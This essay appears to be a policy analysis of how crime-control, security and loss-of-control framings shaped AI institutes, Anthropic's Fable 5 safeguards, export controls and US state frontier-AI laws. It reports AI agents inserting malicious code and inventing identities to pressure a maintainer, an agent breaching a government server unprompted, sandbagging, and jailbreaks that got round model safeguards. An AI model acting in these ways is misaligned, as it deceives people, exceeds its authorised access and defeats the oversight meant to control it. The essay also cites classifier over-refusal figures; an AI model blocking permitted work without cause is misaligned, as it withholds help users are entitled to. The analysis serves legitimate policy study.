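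Misuse remained a large part of the work. Beaumont picked out ten achievements for 2025, including a joint exercise with OpenAI and Anthropic that found dozens of weaknesses in their safeguards against biological misuse. The list also included ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test, and a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants.

In the summer of 2026, the institute encountered loss of control in its own tests. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

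In November the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), set out the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that they believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on all countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and said the institute would publish details of new international standards. He also announced a review of the government's cyber defences after an attack on the work and pensions ministry, so the priorities of 2025 remained.

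### Criminal misuse and bias

The criminal misuse team was the most concrete new part of the 2025 announcement, but it seems to have started slowly. In July, five months after ministers announced it, the institute was advertising for someone to lead the work, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* argued that AI was already aiding cybercrime and impersonation scams, and could make criminals faster and harder to detect.

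The research agenda describes one of the team's methods. The institute worked with other parts of government to write questions asking for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money from a company without its auditors noticing. It reworded the questions many times and put them to a range of models. Another model then graded each answer as substantial help, little help or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that these tests used only text and one question at a time, and measured only whether a model complied. They did not measure whether the answers would make anyone better at embezzling, which the institute planned to study with human participants.

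The agenda listed child abuse images, which ministers had stressed in February, only as an "emerging area" that the institute was exploring. Beaumont did not mention the criminal misuse team in his ten achievements. The omission is weak evidence about the team's size, since the institute keeps some of its methods and aims secret and work with the police is an obvious thing to keep secret. Still, crime was less prominent in the institute's first year under its new name, and alignment more prominent, than the February press release had suggested.

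Bias fared worse, as none of the research areas in the agenda is about bias or free speech. UKTN reported that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, had protested against the narrower remit. Kyle could fairly reply that other programmes covered bias, but the decision was still agenda loss, at least within the institute, because it took bias away from the team that tests leading models before their release.

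The institute kept working on other everyday harms and even expanded that work, though few people would guess so from the word "security". For 2025 it added societal resilience as a subject, which includes overreliance on AI and changes in the labour market. Its researchers on human influence planned to study emotional bonds with chatbots and whether AI advice on health or relationships leaves people better or worse off.

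### Did the name cause any of this?

Ministers renamed the institute, created its criminal misuse team and excluded bias from its work at the same time, so nobody can separate the effect of the name from the effect of the new instructions. Kyle could have given the same instructions without changing the name.

Other causes are more likely than the renaming to explain the growth of work on alignment and control. The institute was already hiring for both teams a month after the renaming, so the plans for them probably predated it. Models were also improving quickly. In December 2025 the institute reported that they could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 percent of the time, up from less than 5 percent in late 2023. In its agenda, the institute attributed changes in its programme to shifts in AI capabilities and risks as well as to government and international priorities.

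The institute's funding doesn't track the name change either. DSIT, the science and technology department that runs the institute, budgeted £66 million for 2025–26 and then £60 million a year until 2029–30. The large increase came in October 2026, when the government promised an additional £120 million. Ministers cited cyber, biological and emerging threats, but AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* also pointed to the security incidents that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had caused during testing.

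The Center for AI Policy noted that some people had come to associate AI safety with emotional harm, a partisan subject in the United States. The new name may have helped the institute stay on good terms with an American administration that disliked such talk, and so keep studying loss of control, though this effect is hard to observe. Any protection was limited. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, recounted how in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. It had no legal power to demand the models under either name.

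Cavanaugh and Camilleri also found that the security remit does set a limit. They wanted the institute to help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, and acknowledged that this would require a political decision to widen its mandate. But this limit applies to the institute's services to industry, not to its research on loss of control.

### The American institute

In June 2025, the U.S. commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and changed its purpose more openly than Britain had. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The center would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, look for hidden backdoors in AI from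 rival countries, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The listed dangers were close to Britain's, but Lutnick wanted to reassure companies more than the public.

Observers read the change in opposite ways. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) describes a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition.

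The center continued to test for misuse. In October 2026 FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described a test of 600 chemistry questions that a company had developed with the center to measure how far models help with work that could be either useful or dangerous. But the center had more tangible handicaps than its name. A month later, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

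The US center's name changed again anyway. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill to rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which is closer to the British institute's name. Instead, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

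Under this third name, the center took up loss of control. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarised advice that the center and two national security bodies published in October 2026 for companies that train and test powerful agents. The advice deals with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. That definition fits the Medicare breach, which had become public only weeks before, but excludes nearly everything Lutnick had listed as a demonstrable risk.

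## How can a crime-control frame narrow which AI counts as acceptable?

Britain's institute kept studying loss of control after ministers renamed it, but it had no power to decide which AI models reached the public. A frame may have more influence through legislators, regulators and AI companies, because they make those decisions.

A crime-control frame can narrow which AI counts as acceptable even if nobody argues that private or open AI is harmful. First, an advocate names a harm, such as a hacker using AI to shut down a hospital. Officials and companies then turn that harm into a test, for example whether a hostile user can get a model to write the code for the attack. A developer can most easily pass this test by keeping the model on its own servers, training it to refuse such requests, recording what users type and finding out who they are. If the leading companies all do this, customers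 and legislators may come to expect it, and anyone who offers a model without these features will have to justify the choice.

The last step is hard to prove, because companies also keep models on their own servers to charge for access, and would probably do so even if hacking were not a concern. The earlier steps are easier to see in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Anthropic also required 30-day retention of customers' data to investigate attempts to get round the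 safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The feared harm was a cyberattack, the test was whether a user could get dangerous help, and the design combined refusals with monitoring.

Other frames lead to other kinds of narrowing.

| Kind of narrowing | What the rule limits | Example | Frame that favours it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
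| By access | Who may use a system | Mythos 5, for approved organisations only | Crime-control, security | Anonymous and foreign users; developers of open-weight models |
| By capability | What any system may be able to do | Proposed bans on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people | Loss of control | Everyone who would have benefited from the capability, including trusted users |
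| By social role | What part a system may play in people's lives | Limits on companion chatbots | Everyday harms | People who want a system in that role |

Limiting access to a dangerous capability does not remove it, so the limit gives power to whoever decides which users to trust, usually a company or a government.

### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, with a much larger safety margin than for any earlier model. When a classifier blocked a request, an older and weaker model answered instead. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported the company's estimate that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

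An average like this can hide a heavy burden on a few professions. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the safeguards blocked almost all questions about biology at launch. Anthropic relaxed them in August, and about 85 percent fewer biology requests went to a weaker model in the company's tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic therefore came to consider most of the previously diverted questions safe to answer.

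Fable 5 also restricted help with developing frontier language models, and at first Anthropic did not show users when this happened. Open-source researchers objected, as did AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and decided to make the restriction visible. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) illustrates the argument for secrecy with speed cameras, since drivers who know where the cameras are can avoid being caught. But an honest user can't tell a hidden restriction from a poor answer, and a researcher may draw the wrong conclusion about what the model can do.

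Some of this narrowing was temporary. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version blocked 60 percent fewer harmless cybersecurity requests, partly because the company now let users look for software flaws, though not develop ways to exploit them. Anthropic also promised business customers a system that would store the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they controlled. It had a commercial reason to make these changes, because unnecessary refusals annoy customers. Legislators who required the same refusals by law would have less reason to revisit them.

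The company also set up a biology access programme with the US government. Such a programme can restore what researchers lost, but only if they apply and the company or officials accept them. A student without a laboratory or a scientist in a country the US government distrusts may still have to use the restricted version.

### Open-weight models

A developer cannot fix an open-weight model's safeguards in this way, because the model runs on other people's computers. Anderljung and Hazell noted that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could disable its safety filter by removing a few lines of code. Every open-weight model would therefore fail a test based on monitoring and excluding users, even if the model were too weak to help any criminal.

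The crime-control frame makes open models look suspicious for much the same reasons that their supporters value them. A lawyer can use one without sending a client's secrets to a technology company, and a researcher can examine its parameters directly. Owners also don't need the developer's permission to keep using it. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off for every customer worldwide because of a government order. No government could have switched off a model already on people's own machines. That would be a disaster if a downloaded model turned out to give real help with biological weapons.

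The danger of an open-weight model depends largely on what it adds to the tools attackers already have. The June order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards, found several software flaws and, in one case, obtained code showing how to exploit the flaw. In Anthropic's own tests, every model could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic had an interest in that result. But if it is right, blocking this behaviour in one closed model protected almost nobody, because an attacker could download Kimi K2.7 instead.

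Small specialised programs can be dangerous too. In 2021 two researchers altered a drug-discovery program so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours, the program, running on an ordinary laptop, had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built the program from public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell still favoured limiting access to such programs, arguing that this would reduce the number of people who could do harm even if a determined expert could build a replacement.

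Developers of open-weight models can take precautions before release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. Anderljung and Hazell described a technique that gives each copy of an image model its own fingerprint, so that investigators can trace an abusive picture to a particular user. They also proposed that developers release such models widely only once adequate safeguards exist, such as capable detection systems. Regulators who adopted this approach would judge an open-weight model by its abilities and the developer's precautions, and would not reject it solely because its use isn't monitored.

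### The Misuse–Use Tradeoff

Almost any attempt to stop misuse also hinders some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse–Use Tradeoff, and judge a restriction by multiplying two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on the misuses caught ÷ average effect on the uses caught)

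The product equals the harm the restriction prevents divided by the benefit it destroys. A value above 1 counts in favour of the restriction, before accounting for the cost of running it and any loss of privacy or freedom.

Suppose a coding assistant receives a million legitimate requests a month, each worth £10 to the person who makes it, and 1,000 requests from criminals. A proposed filter would block 90 percent of the criminal requests and 5 percent of the legitimate ones. If everyone whose request is blocked gives up, the filter prevents 900 crimes and 50,000 legitimate uses worth £500,000 each month. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how bad the crimes are.

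| Average harm of a misuse | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £90,000 | £500,000 | 0.18 |
| £1,000 | £900,000 | £500,000 | 1.8 |
| £100,000 | £90 million | £500,000 | 180 |

In the middle row, the Value Ratio is only 0.1, because honest users gain ten times as much from the assistant as criminals destroy with it. The filter is still worth having because it is well targeted, with a ratio of 18. It breaks even when each crime causes about £556 of harm.

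If half of the blocked criminals do the same damage with an open-weight model, the ratio in the middle row falls to 0.9 and the filter does more harm than good. But blocked honest users lose less if a weaker model answers them, as happened with Fable 5.

The method is less helpful for rare catastrophes. Suppose that ten people a year ask a biology model for help with a weapon that would do £100 billion of damage. A filter stops nine of them, at a cost of £5 million to honest biologists. If each attempt had a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the filter prevents £90 million of expected damage, and the ratio of benefit to cost is 18. If the chance was one in 10 million, the ratio is 0.018. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between those probabilities, and the choice affects the ratio far more than any likely improvement in the filter. Two people may therefore disagree about biology safeguards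 even if they agree on everything that researchers can measure.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act later, by limiting the damage or punishing the offender, because by then it is clearer what somebody has done with a model. They consider limits on capabilities justified when these later measures are inadequate, the harm is severe and the restriction can be well targeted. Restricting nudify apps is easy to justify because they have little legitimate use. Refusals are poorly suited to phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that appears to come from a trusted sender, because a fraudulent email can look just like a marketing email.

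Some computer scientists go further and would put the main defences outside the model. They argue that harm depends on context, which the model often lacks. A criminal can divide an attack into innocent-looking tasks, as the intruders who used Claude Code did in 2025. An email filter or a browser warning can stop a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Such defences work against open-weight models, and some would also stop an AI agent that had gone wrong without a criminal directing it. Defenders also need capable AI to find flaws in their own systems, so a model that refuses to discuss flaws may hurt them more than it hurts attackers who have other tools.

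This case is strongest where victims can recover, as when a bank refunds a stolen payment. It is weaker for a release of nerve gas, which nobody can undo. Anderljung and Hazell therefore wanted limits on access to AI models as well as outside defences for toxins, though they expected measures such as screening orders for chemicals to matter even more.

### When the user is the Pentagon

Filters and identity checks are meant to keep dangerous outsiders away from a model. They do little to prevent misuse by authorised users, the danger that Shlegeris thought advocates were neglecting. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over what an authorised user may do.

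Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use", and when Anthropic would not agree, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. His department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and banned contractors from using them in defence work.

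The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on software whose supplier might block lawful uses. Its position also has democratic support, since voters can remove a government that misuses its army but did not elect Anthropic. But the law may allow kinds of surveillance that were impractical until AI could read everything collected. Anthropic argued that the government was violating its right to free speech by punishing it for opposing these uses.

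Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside one designation because the law behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a supplier openly enforcing contract terms. Lin also found that the government wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

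On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The law in that case covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law applied to "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions. The majority's reading could extend to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*.

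The Pentagon found the company's models unacceptable because of the same refusals that make a model acceptable under the crime-control frame. A defender of the government could reply that soldiers answer to Congress and the courts, while hackers answer to nobody. But that reply relies on Congress and the courts to prevent abuse by soldiers, because a filter designed to keep out criminals won't prevent it.

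### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of two models

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), combines the security and crime-control frames. Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. He also told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. A clause rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence for new models.

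The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified assessment of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 order had also mentioned biological weapons and models that might evade human control. Trump's threshold includes neither, a case of agenda loss. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a week later for mandatory tests in four areas, including biological weapons and loss of control.

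Two days after Amodei's appeal, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for all users. A company that had verified every customer's passport might have kept serving its American users, which gives other developers a reason to start checking their customers' nationality.

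The law firm Mayer Brown, writing in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, described two legal grounds in the letter: a power over emerging technologies essential to national security, and the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. Mayer Brown considered both the control on an AI model and its worldwide reach unprecedented. The Commerce Department had previously held that using software remotely was not an export.

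Unnamed officials instead blamed the company's attitude. One complained of Anthropic's "recklessness" and said its response had damaged trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything, and said officials had asked it to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes without giving details. Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic said the technique had revealed no ability unique to that model. Katie Moussouris, who runs a cybersecurity firm, thought the information Amazon obtained was far more useful to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*.

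In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said his bureau had not sent the decision to other departments for review and did not have to. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm.

The foreign-intelligence reason explains why the letter singled out foreigners, but not why officials acted against one company when, according to Anthropic, rival models could do the same thing. The complaint about Anthropic's attitude would explain why they chose Anthropic, but it is not about how dangerous a model is. Without the government's evaluation, outsiders cannot tell which reason led officials to act.

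The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew all the controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen users of its own new model, according to Ruwitch and Simon's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (2026).

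Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary scheme. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a de facto licensing system and noted in October that the administration had still not published its framework. At Kessler's hearing, the Democrat Gregory Meeks objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies.

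These events are better evidence about official discretion than about the crime-control frame, since the legal grounds concerned national security. But the national-security and crime-control frames both divide users into trusted and untrusted, and both give officials a reason to keep their tests secret. Anthropic had also publicised the danger of Mythos, and it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. The government used Anthropic's concern about the danger but did not adopt that process.

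### Can security lower safety standards?

A security frame can also lead people to accept some AI too easily. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race with China has weakened the standards for military AI. In established safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate. Engineers then have to show that a particular system stays below that level in a particular setting. The strictest category in one common scheme, for example, allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

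Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and some safety organisations have shifted to judging safety by testing a model's general capabilities and how well it resists hostile users. They call this change "safety revisionism". A model could refuse every request from a terrorist and still mistake a school for a military target. They also object that companies, rather than democratic institutions, now decide how much risk is acceptable.

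A test for misuse reveals little about reliability, and the Pentagon dispute illustrates this. The appeals court treated a limit on autonomous weapons as a threat to the supply chain, and the case did not depend on whether Claude was reliable enough for such weapons. The argument that dangerous capabilities are speculative is less convincing. By June 2026 Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than nearly all human experts, so developers had good reason to test for that ability. An agency can require both kinds of test, and it should not clear a model that passes only one for a job that needs both.

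### The case for narrow restrictions

Defenders of access limits can reply that a restricted model should be compared with one the public can't use at all, since that is sometimes the alternative. Anthropic accepted false alarms from Fable 5's classifiers so that the public could use the rest of the model's abilities. Without the classifiers, it might have kept the whole system for a few partners, so on this view safeguards widen access.

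Advocates who use this frame can also point out that a well-drawn rule would exempt most models, for example by applying only to those above a threshold for advanced cyberattack or biological weapons capabilities. Tiered access can give security researchers and biologists the abilities that the public version lacks. Chemical weapons law already works partly like this, since governments control the most dangerous ingredients without treating every chemist as a suspect.

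This defence is persuasive for harms that are both severe and reasonably likely, but it depends on the threshold staying where legislators put it, which is hard to check when the threshold is classified. A list of trusted partners can also favour large American organisations over a university laboratory abroad. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, described a growing tension between controlling access to advanced AI and spreading it widely. Published criteria and a right of appeal would not remove that tension, but they would let an excluded researcher challenge the decision.

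After the withdrawal, Anthropic and several other companies began drafting such criteria for jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires and how easily others could find the technique. The first criterion would prevent officials from treating a closed model as uniquely dangerous when a free download can do the same. Anthropic says the technique that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would have scored low on that criterion.

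## What did the fights over frontier AI laws in California and New York show?

The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 applied to one company, and the government did not publish the evaluation behind it. By then, legislators in California and New York had spent two years trying to write public rules for every developer of frontier models. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. States kept the power to pass such laws after the US Senate voted down a proposed moratorium in July 2025.

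The legislatures passed all three bills, so advocates had persuaded enough lawmakers as early as 2024. The outcome then depended on the governor in each state. Newsom vetoed the first Californian bill and signed the second, but it is hard to tell whether framing changed his decision, because the bills differed in much more than how their supporters described them.

### How the bills defined a catastrophe

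Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both Californian bills. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) dealt with "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. Harm on the same scale counted if a model caused it while acting with limited human oversight and a human who did the same thing would be guilty of a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The definition also covered other harms of similar gravity.

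The comparison with a human criminal addresses a problem that Australian ministers faced after the Medicare breach, when they had a break-in but no offender. SB 1047 judged a model's actions by the standards of criminal law, whether or not anyone had told it to take them. If enough people had died, an agent that switched off hospital alarms to get money out of a supplier could have counted under the bill, whether an extortionist or a legitimate debt collector had sent it. A court would still have had to decide how words such as "intent" apply to software.

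The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The evasion doesn't have to resemble a crime, so the law Newsom signed covers loss of control more explicitly than SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. Its opening findings also list loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks, while SB 1047's findings listed only weapons and cyberattacks.

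SB 53 is the narrower law on cyberattacks by human criminals. It counts a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it leaves out a model that gives a hacker precise instructions. In the campaign Anthropic reported in 2025, humans stepped in only occasionally, and lawyers could argue over whether a similar campaign would qualify even if it did a billion dollars of damage. SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, which account for much of the danger that people already in power will misuse AI.

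New York's original text, the New York State Senate's *S. 6953--B* (2025), set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. It covered harm from weapons and from AI conduct that would be a crime if a person did it and that happened without meaningful human intervention. It mentioned evading control only as one of the dangers a developer had to test for. If a person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor and it could have foreseen and reasonably prevented what the person did. The final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced all this with California's definition.

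| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE, final text of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with yearly revenue above $500 million | Developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models | As in SB 53 |
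| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

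### What Wiener gave up

SB 1047 would have regulated how companies build and release models. Before training began, the bill required a developer to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk. The bill also required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify customers who might be training such a model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the definition of a covered model.

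SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must explain on its website how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and summarise its assessments when it releases a new model. It must then follow its published rules, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. But the law does not specify what those rules must say, and a company can weaken them as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

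The penalties shrank as well. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and these limits rose with the cost of the model. The fines applied only if the violation did harm or created an imminent threat. SB 53 allows a fine for a missing document even if nobody is hurt, but the maximum of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that would have to pay it.

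Wiener made many of these concessions while SB 53 was before the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists 13 changes made to meet opponents' concerns. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, set the revenue threshold at $100 million and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the whistleblower protection, so it does not cover an outside specialist whom a company hires to test a model.

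One amendment limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report a model that acted on its own in a way no user had requested, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. An agent that breaks into a government server, as in the Medicare breach, could arguably meet that test. Under SB 53, developers must report loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent got round another organisation's controls and injured nobody, so SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report it.

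SB 53 contains one duty that SB 1047 lacked. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A company may use a model for months before the public sees it, so this duty covers risks that rules about release miss. But the summaries are confidential, which was another concession.

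The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The group wanted Congress to write a better law rather than copy SB 53.

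### How supporters and opponents described the bills

Supporters of SB 1047 talked mainly about misuse. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, written for security professionals, presented the bill as protection against cyberattacks, automated crime and weapons of mass destruction. Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" that would write into law promises the companies had already made.

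In arguing for SB 53, he put more emphasis on California's technology industry. In his statement in the committee's analysis, he described the bill as proof that "safety does not stifle success". Its official title is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill's registered supporters included AI safety groups such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, as well as the state's union federation, a council of iron workers and Mothers Against Media Addiction.

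In New York, the sponsors again emphasized crime. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) said that the RAISE Act would protect people from "automated crime, bioweapons and other widespread harm". He compared releasing AI without safeguards to letting a child ride in a car without a seatbelt. Loss of control appeared by name only in a quotation from an international report, although his bill covered models that act without human intervention. A misuse frame accompanied both a bill that failed and one that became law in a much weaker form, so the frame alone cannot explain the different outcomes.

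Opponents used several counter-frames, which fit some of the bills better than others. The complaint that lawmakers were regulating speculative dangers had some official support in 2024, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis of SB 1047 that the bill concerned models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". At least for cyberattacks, that complaint was out of date by the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026.

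Another objection was that the rules would hurt start-ups and open-weight developers. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that SB 1047 would harm American innovation. She had a stake in the question, since her own start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). The $100 million threshold protected nearly all small companies from direct duties, but many of them build on models that larger companies publish. SB 1047 made the original developer take reasonable care that modified copies of its model did not cause critical harm. The duty to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled, so the bill did not outlaw open-weight models. The objection was still serious, because a developer would have had to judge in advance what strangers might do with a model it could never recall. In 2025 business groups asked for an exemption for models that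 others had substantially modified. SB 53 does not contain one, but the omission matters less because the law does not forbid any release.

Opponents used China in two different arguments. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as evidence that small developers can build powerful models. They argued that SB 53 should therefore apply to risky models and not just to companies with high revenue. Leading the Future, the industry-backed political network, makes the more familiar argument that America has to win a race against China and needs a single national framework to do so. The race argument was stronger against SB 1047, which could have delayed a release or stopped it altogether. It is much weaker against SB 53, which Anthropic told the committee would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did. Different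 rules in 50 states could still be a burden, though New York reduced that problem when it adopted California's definitions.

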